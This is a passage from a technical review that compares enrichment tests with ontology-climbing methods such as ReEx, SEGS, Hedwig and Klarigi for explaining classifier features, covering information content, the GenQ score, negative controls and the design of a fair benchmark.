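| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.60 | none | none |
| 3 | none | none | none | none |

"None" means that every merge is acceptable, because the ratio cannot exceed 1. With a weight of 3, the rule does nothing. With a weight of 0.3, it blocks a merge one link up if the ancestor covers 15% of the other classes' starting terms, but allows a jump of seven links straight to the root. One would expect a rule against excessive generalisation to get stricter with distance. (If one term is already an ancestor of the other, *d* is zero and the formula divides by zero. The description of the algorithm does not cover this case, which could easily arise in GO.)

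Counting links is also a poor measure of how much a term has been generalised. Resnik points out that in WordNet a single link separates "rabbit ears" from its parent "television antenna", a small step, and "phytoplankton" from its parent "living thing", a large one.

Two terms can also have more than one lowest common ancestor. Nickel and gold have two candidates, and the pseudocode for Ancestry returns one without specifying how to choose. Researchers working on GO usually take the candidate that covers the least, known as the most informative common ancestor, according to Bible, Sun and colleagues (2017) in *The effects of shared information on semantic calculations in the gene ontology*. The paper also describes methods that keep several shared ancestors, on the grounds that different paths through the ontology reflect different interpretations of a term.

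Two words can share a misleading ancestor because of an unintended meaning. In Resnik's data, "tobacco" and "horse" share a more specific ancestor than "tobacco" and "alcohol" do, because "horse" is slang for heroin and WordNet puts it under "narcotic" along with "tobacco". A method that looks for specific shared ancestors is especially prone to this error, and the resulting term looks like a precise finding.

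### Information content

Resnik's alternative to counting links is to measure how common a term is. The information content of a term *t* is

$$IC(t) = -\log p(t)$$

where *p(t)* is the probability that a randomly chosen item falls under *t*. Rare terms have high information content and common terms have low information content.

The count must follow the ancestor rule. Resnik estimated the probabilities from a million words of American English and counted each occurrence of "dime" towards "dime", "coin" and every other term above it. Bible and colleagues describe the same procedure for GO, where a term occurs whenever it or any of its descendants appears in the annotations. The root then has a probability of 1 and an information content of zero. If we counted only direct annotations, a broad term that curators rarely assign would look very specific.

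Resnik tested the measure by scoring the similarity of two nouns as the information content of their most informative common ancestor. Over 28 pairs of nouns, these scores had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings, compared with 0.66 for counting links and 0.90 for a repeat of the survey with other people. A third measure, based on the logarithm of the number of links, did better than information content on these pairs but worse on a later set. Information content still seems a better guide to how specific a term is than its depth in the hierarchy.

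A term's information content depends on how complete the annotations are. A term that few genes carry because few people have studied it has the same information content as one that really applies to few genes.

### GenQ, the generalisation score

Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues use information content to measure how far ReEx has generalised. Their score, GenQ, is one minus the average information content of the terms in a list *T*, after dividing by the highest information content of any term in the ontology:

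$$\operatorname{GenQ}(T) = 1 - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{IC(t)}{IC_{\max}}$$

We can calculate the information content of terms in the forum example by counting each of the 1,000 words once and using natural logarithms. The most specific terms cover one word, so the highest value is log 1,000 ≈ 6.91.

| Term | Words covered | Information content | GenQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| collie | 1 | 6.91 | 0 |
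| canine | 12 | 4.42 | 0.36 |
| mammal | 40 | 3.22 | 0.53 |
| animal | 60 | 2.81 | 0.59 |
| object | 600 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| root | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |

For GO, Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues approximate the highest information content as the logarithm of the number of terms, which is about 10.7 for 44,700 terms. A term that covers just one of the 19,412 mapped genes has an information content of about 9.9, so the approximation gives it a GenQ of 0.08 instead of zero, which hardly affects comparisons between lists.

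A more serious problem is that the root gets a perfect GenQ score. "Object" gets 0.93, although it covers about as many of the selected "pets" words as a random draw would. GenQ depends only on how common the terms are, not on the selected features, the class or the model, so a list of terms picked at random from the top of the ontology would score well.

Averaging also ranks some lists oddly. A list of "collie" and "object" scores 0.46, slightly above the 0.45 for "canine" and "mammal". Most readers would find the second list more helpful, because "collie" is just a raw word and "object" covers most of the vocabulary.

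In Cerna and Kutsia's framework, a generalisation problem needs one relation that defines what counts as a generalisation and another that defines which generalisations are preferable. The more specific of two descriptions is preferable in least general generalisation, whereas the more general is preferable in GenQ. Without another constraint, GenQ's preference makes the problem trivial, because the best description of any set of features is the root of the ontology.

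So only the rule about overlap with other classes limits how general the terms become in ReEx. The root covers all the other classes' starting terms, so its ratio is 1, and Selective staircase rejects it at any threshold below 1. Ancestry rejects it only if *d* · *w* is at most 2. With a weight of 3, Ancestry can keep merging until it runs out of pairs. In a simple tree, setting aside pairs where *d* is zero, this leaves each class with one term, the least general generalisation of all its starting terms. For a mixed set like the 50 "pets" words, that term is probably the root. "Cars" could easily end up with the root as well, and both explanations would then score a perfect 1 without distinguishing the classes.

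A higher GenQ therefore does not mean a better explanation. A later master's thesis by ReEx's first author, *Razlage modelov strojnega učenja s posploševanjem predznanja* (Stepišnik Perdih, 2024), supports this. It presents a different method that combines clustering with a new way of generalising features. Domain experts who judged the results found the generalisations sensible but too general for their needs, and the thesis suggests that other groups of users might benefit more.

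## Enrichment tests and ontology climbing compared

In 2021, Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues tested ReEx's two climbing algorithms on nine sets of gene-expression data. They concluded that both "out-perform generic generalization commonly employed by e.g., statistical enrichment analysis approaches". The experiments do not support this claim, because the only baseline was direct mapping and no enrichment test was included.

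### What the ReEx experiments found

The nine data sets have between 32 and 801 samples each, divided into three to five classes, such as subtypes of breast cancer. For each data set, Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues trained a support vector machine and two classifiers that combine many decision trees (a random forest and gradient boosting). They then ran both algorithms with two sizes of initial filter, three thresholds for Selective staircase and four weights for Ancestry. They report about 500 configurations, although the settings they list multiply to 378.

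They measured the number of terms in each explanation and its GenQ, which rises as terms become more general. Ancestry consistently scored higher on GenQ than direct mapping, and Selective staircase did so less consistently. Both returned notably fewer terms than direct mapping. The results are means and standard deviations over the settings, so the standard deviations show how much the results vary with the settings, not how much they would vary with new samples. Ancestry's averages include the quarter of its settings that used a weight of 3, at which its rule accepts every merge.

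Looser settings made both algorithms climb further. This raised Ancestry's GenQ but sometimes lowered Selective staircase's, even though an ancestor term can't be more specific than the terms below it. One possible explanation is that GenQ is an average over terms. Suppose a class has one very specific term with a GenQ of 0 and two broad terms with 0.8 each. Merging the broad terms into a single term with 0.9 lowers the average from 0.53 to 0.45, although the merged term is more general than either original.

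As an example of the output, Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues give the most general terms for two subtypes of breast cancer:

| Subtype 1 | Subtype 2 |
| --- | --- |
| protein homodimerization activity | protein homodimerization activity |
| protein heterodimerization activity | ATP binding |
| ubiquitin protein ligase binding | neutrophil degranulation |
| magnesium ion binding | DNA-binding transcription activator activity |
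| calmodulin binding | detection of smells |

They describe the two lists as notably different, and four of the five terms in each list differ. They also say that a domain expert could verify such terms within seconds, but they do not report asking one. It is not obvious how an expert would judge these terms, since six of the nine distinct ones only name something that proteins bind to, and a link between smell and a subtype of breast cancer would need an explanation.

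An enrichment test would at least show which of these terms are unusually common among the selected genes. If 100 of the data set's 1,213 genes fell under "ATP binding", 50 random genes would include about four of them, so finding four among the selected genes would not be evidence of a link to subtype 2. The example does not include the counts needed to check this.

### What an enrichment baseline would have changed

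The experiments show that both algorithms shorten the list and that Ancestry reliably makes it more general. They leave open whether an enrichment test on the same genes would have given broader, fewer or more accurate terms.

Adding the test and comparing GenQ scores would not have shown which method is better. In the forum example with eight selected animal words, "canine", "mammal" and "animal" all have p-values below 0.01 before correction, and together they have a GenQ of 0.49. If no selected "cars" word is an animal, Selective staircase climbs to at least "animal", which scores 0.59. This difference comes only from how many levels each method reports, since a user of the test who kept only the broadest of the three terms would also get 0.59.

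GenQ is also undefined for an empty list, because the formula divides by the number of terms. Empty lists would be common if Bensmail's tumour classifiers are typical, since 199 of the 200 panels had no significant term against the filtered genes. Anyone comparing the methods would have to either skip these cases, which would hide the test's main strength, or count them as failures, which would penalise the test for returning nothing when no term is significant.

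Later work does not seem to fill the gap, and no comparison with an enrichment test appears to have been published. ReEx's developers also applied it to three text data sets and measured how general the explanations were and how much they overlapped. Neither measure compares the terms with those that random features would produce. Stepišnik Perdih's 2024 thesis demonstrated its method on an artificial domain and two real data sets. Its expert opinions are a better measure than GenQ, but they do not replace a comparison with an enrichment test.

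### Random words

No direct comparison is available, so the forum classifier serves here as an example of where the methods should differ. This case and the next two are based on reasoning about how the methods work, not on experiments.

Suppose we replace the selected words for each class with 50 random words. The null hypothesis of the over-representation test is then true, so with a false discovery rate of 5%, at most about one random set in 20 should produce any significant term.

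Climbing always returns terms, because it either replaces a term or keeps it. Suppose each word has one starting term and the threshold is 0.2. A random set of 50 words contains three animal words on average, or 6%, so the other class hardly ever blocks "animal". In about 92% of draws, both sets contain at least one animal word, and Selective staircase would then describe both "pets" and "cars" as "animal" or something broader.

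This explanation would be worthless, but it would beat direct mapping on GenQ and contain fewer terms. An explanation of random genes would probably do the same. If so, the ReEx results do not show that the selected genes had anything in common. Running ReEx on random genes from the nine data sets would be an easy way to check.

Real enrichment tests are less reliable than this example suggests, because features are correlated. *A Comparison of Gene Set Analysis Methods* measured the false positives of 16 methods by shuffling the class labels of 42 data sets, 50 times each. At a cut-off of 1%, the over-representation test found 2.5% of gene sets significant, and CAMERA found 0.47%. Four methods, including preranked GSEA, produced false positives at 4.8 to 37.9 times the expected rate. So a poorly chosen test can also return many terms when there is no real signal. But researchers can measure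 and reduce this error rate, whereas ReEx has no setting that makes it return an empty list.

A method can return nothing without using a statistical test. In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, researchers asked language models to name the shared function of a set of genes, or to answer that the proteins were unrelated if the models had zero confidence. GPT-4, now an old model, declined to name 87% of fully random sets. It still named the other 13%, and no comparable figure is available for ReEx.

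### A single important word

Suppose that "hamster" accounts for most of the classifier's "pets" score and that the other 49 selected words name unrelated things. The over-representation test gives all 50 words equal weight. A term that covers only "hamster" has a p-value of 50/1,000, or 0.05, and a term that also covers other words, none of them selected, has a larger p-value. Correction for multiple tests then makes it practically impossible for "hamster" to produce a significant term.

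*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) contains a real case of this in its over-representation tests on lists of important genes from immune cells, which used the measured genes as the comparison set. For one list, each of the six leading terms contained just one gene from the list, and for four of them that gene was CD69. The odds ratio, a measure of the strength of enrichment, reached 27.5 for one term, but its corrected p-value was 0.14. On another list, three genes from the same gene set were enough for a corrected p-value that rounds to zero, so the test can work with few genes but needs more than one.

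Selective staircase has no such limit. It moves a lone "hamster" up to "animal" or beyond, as long as the "cars" words allow it. Ancestry is more conservative because every merge needs a second term, though the two terms may be unrelated.

Neither method describes this model well. The enrichment test misses the word that matters most, while "animal" wrongly suggests that a post about goats would also score high. The best summary is "hamster" with its attribution. Any method that reports concept terms should probably also list the few features with the largest attributions, since a summary of 50 features can easily hide the model's dependence on one.

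### A misleading annotation

In the last case, the "cars" word "jaguar" is annotated as an animal, so Selective staircase cannot use "mammal" for "pets" at a threshold of zero.

The over-representation test for "pets" doesn't use the selected "cars" words. "Jaguar" matters only because it is one of the 40 mammals in the comparison set. Correcting its annotation reduces the count to 39 and lowers the p-value for seven selected mammals from 0.0027 to 0.0023. This stability is useful because any large set of annotations contains some errors and ambiguous words.

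But ignoring the other class is also a weakness. If the selected "cars" words also included seven mammals, "mammal" would be significant for both classes and would not help tell them apart. ReEx's overlap rule is meant to prevent this, which is a sensible goal.

An enrichment test can also look for terms that separate the classes, without rejecting a term because of a single word. We take the 100 words selected for either class as the comparison set and test whether mammals are more common among the 50 "pets" words. With seven mammals for "pets" and only "jaguar" for "cars", the p-value is 0.03. Without "jaguar" it would be 0.006, so the mistaken annotation weakens the result but does not rule the term out. This test needs more mammals to reach significance than the usual one, because its comparison set has 100 words instead of 1,000, and it answers a narrower question. A user who wants to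 know both whether "mammal" is unusual and whether it separates the classes needs both tests.

### Strengths and weaknesses

| | Over-representation test | Ontology climbing in ReEx |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error control | Limits false findings, if the null hypothesis suits the features | None |
| Contrast between classes | Needs an additional test | Part of the stopping rule |
| Specificity | Reports terms at any level that passes | Depends on the threshold or weight |
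| Coverage of the selected features | Often partial, sometimes zero | Nearly complete for annotated features |
| Readability | From no terms to many overlapping ones | Shorter than direct mapping, but may be too broad |

Error control seems the most important difference. A reader can ignore a redundant term or look up a more specific one, but cannot tell from a list of plausible terms whether random features would have produced a similar list.

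Ontology climbing clearly covers more of the selected words than an enrichment test. If "mammal" is the only significant term and covers seven of the 50 selected words, the test leaves the other 43 unexplained. ReEx replaces a term only with one of its ancestors, so the final terms still cover almost every annotated word. However, these include words that reached the top 50 by accident, and a term included only to cover one of them makes the explanation worse.

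The advantage in readability is harder to judge, because nobody seems to have shown readers the output of both methods. Climbing avoids much of the repetition in a plain test's results, but methods such as elim do too, so comparing climbing only with a plain test would overstate its advantage.

### Using a test and a climb together

The two methods can also be combined. *Detection of genes with differential expression dispersion unravels the role of autophagy*, a study of several cancers, starts with over-representation tests at a false discovery rate of 5%. It groups closely related significant terms and keeps the one with the lowest p-value from each group. To compare cancers, it groups the remaining terms again and climbs the Gene Ontology to find a generic term that all members of a group share.

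This order limits climbing to features that show enrichment, but the resulting generic term is a label for a group of significant terms and may not be enriched itself. For example, if "canine" and "rodent" are both significant, "mammal" could still fail the test because the model doesn't respond to any other mammals.

The reverse order is to let the climb propose terms and then test them. *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with functions that language models propose. It converts descriptions of genes and functions into vectors and tests whether a proposed function lies unusually close to the genes on the list. The best two models detected 95.2% to 98.4% of true associations, with a specificity of 72.7% to 84.3%, so 16% to 27% of unrelated functions still passed. The test is far from strict,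 but without it the proposals would have no known error rate.

The ordinary formula would give p-values that are too small for ReEx's terms, because the climb already used the selected features to choose those terms. A better null model repeats the whole climb on random selected sets. In the forum example with a threshold of 0.2, about 96% of random "pets" sets would lead to "animal" or something broader. The appearance of "animal" would therefore mean almost nothing, though the number of selected words under it could still be surprising.

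### A fair experiment

A fair comparison would give every method the same model, attributions, selected features and annotations. All methods should follow only "is a" and "part of" links, since ReEx's use of regulation links would otherwise confound the result. The enrichment test should use the model's own features as its comparison set. Researchers should also record the database release and software version, since Bensmail warns that others cannot reproduce the results without them.

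The methods should include direct mapping, a plain over-representation test, a version such as elim that reduces repetition, both ReEx algorithms, and a climb that includes a test. Researchers should choose the settings on separate data. Simillion and colleagues point out that developers can adjust a simulation until it favours their own method, so someone with no stake in any of the methods should ideally design it.

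The experiment also needs cases with a known answer. *Studying Limits of Explainability by Integrated Gradients for Gene Expression Models* (Bontonou, Haget and colleagues, 2023) offers a good starting point. It simulates 9,900 samples with 15,000 genes and 33 classes, and makes 37 planted pathways more active in each class. A logistic regression classified 99.5% of test samples correctly, but only 72% of the 370 genes with the highest attributions in a sample belonged to the planted pathways. When pathways could overlap, this fell to 43%, so even a perfect summary method would start from a list in which most genes were outside the planted pathways.

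These simulations would need a hierarchy above the pathways to test climbing. They also fix which pathways distinguish the classes, not which ones the trained model uses. A model can reach high accuracy with only some of them, and a summary that leaves out the rest would be correct. A hand-built classifier avoids this problem because we set its weights. We could give weight only to canine words, so that "canine" is the right answer and "animal" is too broad. Other versions could use all mammal words, a single word, or 50 unrelated words.

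The selected sets should also contain realistic errors. *Markov Chain Ontology Analysis (MCOA)* marks some categories in an ontology as active, then adds each unrelated gene with a probability of 0.1 and drops each related gene with a probability of 0.25. Applied to the 40 mammal words, these rates would give a set of about 30 mammals and 96 other words. A random set of 126 words would contain only about five mammals, so a test should easily detect the excess of mammals. Smaller terms such as "canine" would be a harder and more useful test.

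Several negative controls would show how often each method finds a theme that does not exist:

- **Random features**, matched to the real selected set on frequency.
- **Models without relevant knowledge**, either trained on shuffled labels or left with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparisons with randomised networks, because some effects are large relative to chance but no larger than those in a network that has learned nothing.
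- **Decoy terms.** *FoPA* builds decoy pathways by putting random genes into the structure of real ones. For an ontology, we could keep the hierarchy and shuffle which features carry which annotations.

The shuffled labels can also test the scoring. *Down-weighting overlapping genes improves gene set analysis* used them to check that its benchmark gave worse results when the labels were meaningless. If a score stays the same after shuffling, it does not measure anything about the classes.

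Overlapping terms can inflate a method's score. Lomoio and colleagues count every significant term that matches a keyword as a true positive, but count each missed keyword only once. With five keywords, a method that returns one matching term gets an F1 score of 0.33. If it returns ten variants of that term, all matching the same keyword, it gets 0.83 without finding anything else. A fair score would count each planted term once and give partial credit for a near miss according to how much broader or narrower it is. It should treat an empty list as correct for random features and as a failure when there is a planted theme.

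The enrichment test should do better on the negative controls. The result is harder to predict when the selected set contains several small themes, each too weak to be significant. Climbing might well have found a single sensible term for the keratinisation genes that Bensmail's test missed. The experiment would have to test whether climbing finds such themes often enough to make up for the spurious ones it reports.

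## Searching for rules made of ontology terms

ReEx joins a class's final terms with "and" but never checks whether anything has all of them. Other ontology methods search for such combinations directly. Suppose the forum classifier's words also have annotations for where a thing is usually found. "Home" covers 100 of the 1,000 words, including nine of the 50 selected for "pets".

| Term | Words | Selected | Expected | *p* |
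| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mammal | 40 | 7 | 2 | 0.0027 |
| home | 100 | 9 | 5 | 0.05 |
| mammal and home | 10 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.000002 |

"Mammals found in the home" is close to "pets", which was not available as a single WordNet term. The combination also has a far smaller p-value than either of its parts. But with 500 terms of each kind there are 250,000 pairs to test, and the first Benjamini–Hochberg threshold at 5% falls to 0.0000002. Unless enough other pairs also have small p-values, this one isn't significant either.

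### How SEGS builds and tests combinations

*SEGS* (Trajkovski, Lavrač and Tolar, 2008) combines up to four terms: a molecular function, a biological process, a cellular component and a pathway from KEGG, a database of hand-drawn maps of the reactions in cells. A gene belongs to the combination only if it falls under every term. SEGS can also replace a term's genes with the genes that interact with them. Even without interactions, about 47 trillion combinations were possible in 2007.

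SEGS considers only combinations that contain enough of the top-ranked genes, for example three of the first 100 or ten of the first 300. It starts with the broadest terms and moves to narrower ones. Under the ancestor rule, a narrower term can't contain a gene that its parent lacks, so when a combination has too few top genes, SEGS can skip all narrower versions of it. In data on two types of leukaemia, this left 210,762 gene sets for acute lymphoblastic leukaemia.

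SEGS then scores every set with Fisher's test, GSEA and PAGE, and adds up the three ranks. It drops a set if another is both more specific and more enriched. SEGS therefore combines generalising and testing, using the hierarchy to generate candidate sets and the tests to choose among them.

To allow for the size of the search, SEGS shuffles the patients' class labels 1,000 times, each time ranking the genes again and recording the best score of any set. A real set's adjusted p-value is the share of shuffles whose best score beats that set's score. Shuffling breaks any real link between genes and classes, so these best scores show how well a set can score by chance. The method also accounts for overlap between sets, which a correction based only on the number of combinations would ignore.

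In the leukaemia results, the single term "DNA metabolic process" has a PAGE *Z* of 4.47 and an adjusted p-value of 0.003. One of the combinations has a higher *Z*, 5.11, but its adjusted p-value is 0.015. Searching more combinations produces more high scores by chance, so a combination needs a higher score than a single term to reach the same adjusted p-value.

The best combination met this stricter standard, with a *Z* of 8.92 and adjusted p-values of 0.001 on all three tests. The lowest adjusted p-values for single terms were 0.012 on Fisher's test, 0.004 on GSEA and 0.003 on PAGE. These adjusted p-values are better evidence for combinations than the raw scores, because the best raw score nearly always rises when there are many more candidates.

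The adjusted p-values could be too small. Trajkovski and colleagues describe recomputing the scores after each shuffle, but they don't mention rebuilding the gene sets. The real search kept only sets with several top-ranked genes. If the shuffled searches reused those sets, they were less likely to find a high score than if they had rebuilt the sets after each shuffle. Trajkovski and colleagues leave a study of false positives to future work.

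The winning description is also hard to read. It covers 41 genes that bind DNA and interact both with genes active in the nucleoplasm (the fluid of the cell nucleus) and with genes involved in modifying histones, the proteins that package DNA. A combination of terms can be more specific than a single term but a worse summary for readers.

### How Hedwig refines rules

Hedwig, a later system from the same institute, takes labelled examples, one or more ontologies, and the annotations that connect them. It begins with rules made of general terms and refines them with more specific ones (Škrlj, Kralj and Lavrač, 2019, *CBSSD*). ReEx works in the opposite direction, from specific terms to general ones. For the forum classifier, Hedwig's examples would be the 1,000 words, labelled as selected or not. A rule could start with "object", narrow to "animal" and then "mammal", and finally add "home".

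Hedwig can judge rules by several measures. One is weighted relative accuracy:

$$\text{WRAcc} = \frac{\text{Cov}}{N}\left(\frac{\text{TP}}{\text{Cov}} - \frac{N_C}{N}\right)$$

*Cov* is the number of examples the rule covers, *TP* is how many of those belong to the target class, and *N<sub>C</sub>* is the size of that class among all *N* examples. Multiplying out the brackets gives the observed count minus the expected count, divided by *N*. The measure therefore uses the same two counts as an enrichment test. Another option is lift, which divides the observed count by the expected count.

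| Rule | Observed | Expected | WRAcc | Lift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| object | 31 | 30 | 0.0010 | 1.03 |
| animal | 8 | 3 | 0.0050 | 2.7 |
| mammal | 7 | 2 | 0.0050 | 3.5 |
| canine | 5 | 0.6 | 0.0044 | 8.3 |
| mammal and home | 6 | 0.5 | 0.0055 | 12 |

Neither measure is a probability, so Hedwig also uses Fisher's test to check its rules. At each step, it keeps and refines only a fixed number of the best rules, called the beam. This saves time but can miss good rules. "Object" scores poorly, and if it drops out of the beam too early, the search may never reach "canine". Hedwig also favours sets of rules that cover different examples, which makes it less likely to report "canine" and "mammal" together.

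*Finding semantic patterns in omics data using concept rule learning* (Malinka, Železný and Kléma, 2020) presents sem1R, a program that looks for rules about genes and samples together. One of its rules says that genes for making proteins in the cytoplasm tend to be active in the thorax of fruit flies. The program skips redundant rules such as "canine and mammal", which covers the same words as "canine". It also skips any rule that could not beat the current best even if further refinement removed all its errors. Skipping these rules makes the search faster but doesn't reduce the risk of chance findings.

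On one set of fruit fly data, sem1R examined 26,460 rules in 22 seconds. A search without these shortcuts examined 22 million in three and a half hours and found rules of the same quality. The skipped rules were redundant or could not have been the best, so sem1R's best rule is still selected from far more than 26,460 candidates. Malinka and colleagues used a significance level of 1% for each rule, which is weak protection against chance findings in a search that large. They compared sem1R only with the slower search, not with enrichment analysis.

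### CBSSD and single-term enrichment

CBSSD (community-based semantic subgroup discovery) places a list of genes or proteins in a network of known biological links, finds communities of closely connected members, and uses Hedwig to find rules that describe each community. Škrlj and colleagues compared these rules with single terms from a stricter version of Fisher's test. They used ten lists of 116 to 1,296 proteins, on subjects such as DNA repair and diabetes, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to both methods.

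Rules that used a network called BioMine and a reduced version of GO ranked first on weighted relative accuracy, but they were not significantly better than single terms from the same network and ontology. Both did significantly better than single terms from a different network, so the choice of network seems to have mattered more than combining terms. Single terms generally covered more of each list.

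The comparison also used information content, measured in a way that favours rules. Škrlj and colleagues add up the information content of a rule's terms, which is correct only if the terms are independent. In the forum example, "canine and mammal" would score 4.42 + 3.22 = 7.64, more than the 6.91 for "collie", even though it covers exactly the same words as "canine". Hedwig may avoid a rule this redundant, but the sum still exaggerates how specific any rule with related terms is. Even with this bias, the best rules had no significant advantage over the best single terms on the highest information content in a list.

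Combining terms gave shorter results in two case studies. For a list of more than 300 proteins with variants at their binding sites, CBSSD covered 12.0% of the list with 218 terms, while ordinary enrichment covered 12.3% with 881. For 153 proteins related to cancer, both methods covered 96.7%, CBSSD with 230 terms and ordinary enrichment with 360.

Some of the rules in these case studies have little statistical support. One, with a p-value of 0.09, combines "water-immersion restraint stress", a response to being held in water, with DNA binding and a stage of cell division. For a chart comparing the two methods' terms, Škrlj and colleagues relaxed the threshold to 0.5 to see patterns they would otherwise have treated as noise. A threshold that loose is fine for exploring data, but the results don't show that rules find real patterns that enrichment misses. All ten lists in the main comparison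 came from real biology, so it can't show how many rules either method would find in random lists.

### Klarigi and patients' symptoms

*Klarigi* (Slater, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes groups of patients by their symptoms and other medical findings. It scores each term on how many patients in the group have it, how strongly it is associated with that group rather than others, and how specific it is. It can report all the terms that meet its thresholds, or choose a smaller set that covers as many patients as possible. A patient needs only one of the terms to be covered, so the terms are joined by "or", whereas SEGS and Hedwig join terms with "and".

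In the main test, the researchers extracted terms from the discharge notes of 991 hospital admissions, 699 for pneumonia and 292 for pulmonary embolism (a blockage of an artery in the lungs). They set aside about 20% of the admissions and used the rest to choose terms. The AUC in the table is the probability that a patient with the disease gets a higher score than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

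| Source of terms | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, embolism | Embolism patients covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enrichment | 0.989 | 0.575 | 15% |
| Klarigi, all terms | 0.996 | 0.858 | 72% |
| Klarigi, smaller set | 0.992 | 0.825 | 65% |

Klarigi did much better than enrichment on pulmonary embolism. The main difference is that enrichment found only one significant term, while Klarigi has no significance cut-off and could use many weaker ones. The enrichment baseline was also strict, using a Bonferroni correction and the larger of two p-values for each term. Controlling the false discovery rate instead might have let more terms through. Combining terms doesn't explain Klarigi's advantage, because the list of all individually chosen terms scored slightly higher than the smaller set.

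The scoring helped Klarigi too, because it weighted terms by Klarigi's own measure of how well they separate the groups. With an outside measure of term similarity, the AUCs for embolism were 0.561 for enrichment and 0.661 to 0.675 for Klarigi, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

In a second test, on 19 patients with a rare genetic disease, Klarigi's terms were closer to a curated description of the disease than the enrichment terms were (similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, against 0.56 to 0.61). The patient records and the curated description both draw on published literature, so they may not be fully independent. Slater and colleagues say that the two methods solve different problems, and that this is the main reason for Klarigi's better results.

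Klarigi shows another way to deal with chance findings, which is to test the chosen terms together on patients who played no part in choosing them. Of the 22 terms in its smaller set for pneumonia, 18 had p-values above 0.05 for how well they separated the groups, even before correction. An enrichment test would reject those 18, yet the full set worked very well on the held-out patients. Because this tests the set as a whole, it doesn't rule out that some of the terms are chance findings.

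### Describing data or explaining a model

SEGS, CBSSD, Klarigi and sem1R all describe groups in data without needing a trained classifier, but it would be easy to apply some of them to a classifier. SEGS could rank features by attribution, and Hedwig could compare selected features with unselected ones, as in the forum example. However, SEGS's correction would then require training a new classifier for every shuffle of the labels.

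Vavpetič, Podpečan and Lavrač (2013), in *Semantic subgroup explanations*, come closer to explaining something a program has learned. They start with a learned rule, such as one that picks out bank customers who have a gold account and don't live in Cosenza. They then rank the attributes by how well they separate these customers from the rest, and give the ranking to a system like SEGS. In this example, the explanation is "account".

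That describes the customers the rule selects more than the rule itself. An attribute can rank high because it differs between the two groups, even if it isn't in the rule. "Account" also covers classic and student accounts, so the explanation doesn't show that these customers have gold accounts.

### Naming the hidden units of an image classifier

Concept induction starts from a trained model and looks for names for its hidden units, the internal components of a neural network. Each unit produces a number, its activation, for every input. The method gathers images that activate a unit strongly and images that barely activate it, then searches an ontology for a concept that fits the first group and not the second.

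Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, applied this to a classifier of scenes such as kitchens and streets. Their ontology was a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia. People had already labelled the objects in the images, and the researchers linked each object to the class with exactly the same name. They used these labels only to explain the classifier, which never received them.

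The search scores a concept *E* by its coverage:

$$\text{coverage}(E) = \frac{|Z_1| + |Z_2|}{|P \cup N|}$$

*P* is the set of strongly activating images and *N* the set of weakly activating ones. *Z*<sub>1</sub> contains the images in *P* that fit the concept, and *Z*<sub>2</sub> contains the images in *N* that don't. Coverage is therefore the share of images that the concept sorts correctly. It can mislead when the sets differ in size. With 20 images in *P* and 180 in *N*, a concept that fits no image at all would still have a coverage of 0.9.

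Dalal and colleagues also got names from CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text, and from the language model GPT-4. They reported that concept induction was competitive with both. The comparison is now mostly of historical interest, because much stronger models could propose names today.

### Confirming the names on new images

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different image collection and network. Their classifier distinguished ten kinds of scene with a validation accuracy of 92.7%. They studied the 64 units of a layer near the output. An image counted as positive for a unit if the unit's activation was at least 80% of the highest value observed, and as negative if it was at most 20%.

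For each proposed name, they collected up to 100 new images from Google and used them in two steps:

1. With 80% of the images, they checked whether the unit responded to at least four in five. This confirmed the names of 32 units.
2. With the other 20%, they used a Mann–Whitney test to check whether the unit responded more strongly to these images than to images collected for other names. Of the 32 units, 29 passed at the 5% level.

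Both steps are needed because a unit that responds to almost everything would pass the first. In the second step, one unit named "field" responded to 85% of the field images, but its median activation for those images (0.98) was not significantly different from its median for the others (0.73). For the unit named "crosswalk", the medians were 3.20 for crosswalk images and 0 for the others.

Enrichment analysis uses its test to help choose a term, so the p-value has to account for all the other terms that could have been chosen. Concept induction chooses a unit's name by coverage, then uses the Mann–Whitney test to check that name on images that had no influence on the choice. Each unit therefore needs only one test, however many of the 2 million classes the search considered. Correcting for all 64 units would lower the threshold to about 0.0008, and 26 of the 29 would still pass.

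A confirmed name isn't necessarily the best one. One unit is named "broccoli, cheese", which is odd for a classifier of rooms, streets and mountains. Pictures of broccoli and cheese could activate the unit because it responds to food in general, or to dining tables. Testing broader and narrower names on new images would help show which fits best. Six other units share the name "snowy mountain", which is nearly the same as one of the ten scenes, so for those units the method adds little to the classifier's own labels.

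Sen Sarma and colleagues note that the earlier study confirmed only 19 units. Because the images and the network both changed, the rise to 32 shows that the method can work on more than one classifier, but not that it has improved. Half of the units still have no confirmed name.

Enrichment analysis could use fresh data in the same way. We could train one forum classifier on half of the posts and use it to choose a term, then train another on the other half and test only that term. If we chose "mammal" using the first classifier and the second also selected seven mammals, the p-value of 0.0027 would need no correction for the other 499 terms. But this check would not remove biases that affect both halves, such as the advantage of common words.

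## Whether an enriched term shows what the model relies on

Fresh data can confirm that "mammal" is enriched among the forum classifier's top words. Readers usually want to know something else, which is whether the classifier relies on mammals. Getting from the test result to that conclusion takes four statements:

1. The attributions are faithful, so the top words are the ones the model really uses.
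2. The selected set is stable, so an equally good model would give much the same words.
3. The term is truly over-represented among those words.
4. The model therefore uses the concept that the term names.

An enrichment test measures only whether a term is over-represented in the selected set. A valid test can still mislead if the attributions are wrong or the selected set is arbitrary. Even if the attributions are right, the set is not arbitrary, and the term is over-represented, concluding that the model relies on the concept requires further evidence.

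### Masking tests of faithfulness

The usual way to check attributions is to mask features in order of importance and watch the prediction. With a faithful ranking, the prediction should change quickly when the most important features go first and slowly when the least important go first. Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative analysis of gene expression profiling*, measure this as a prediction gap:

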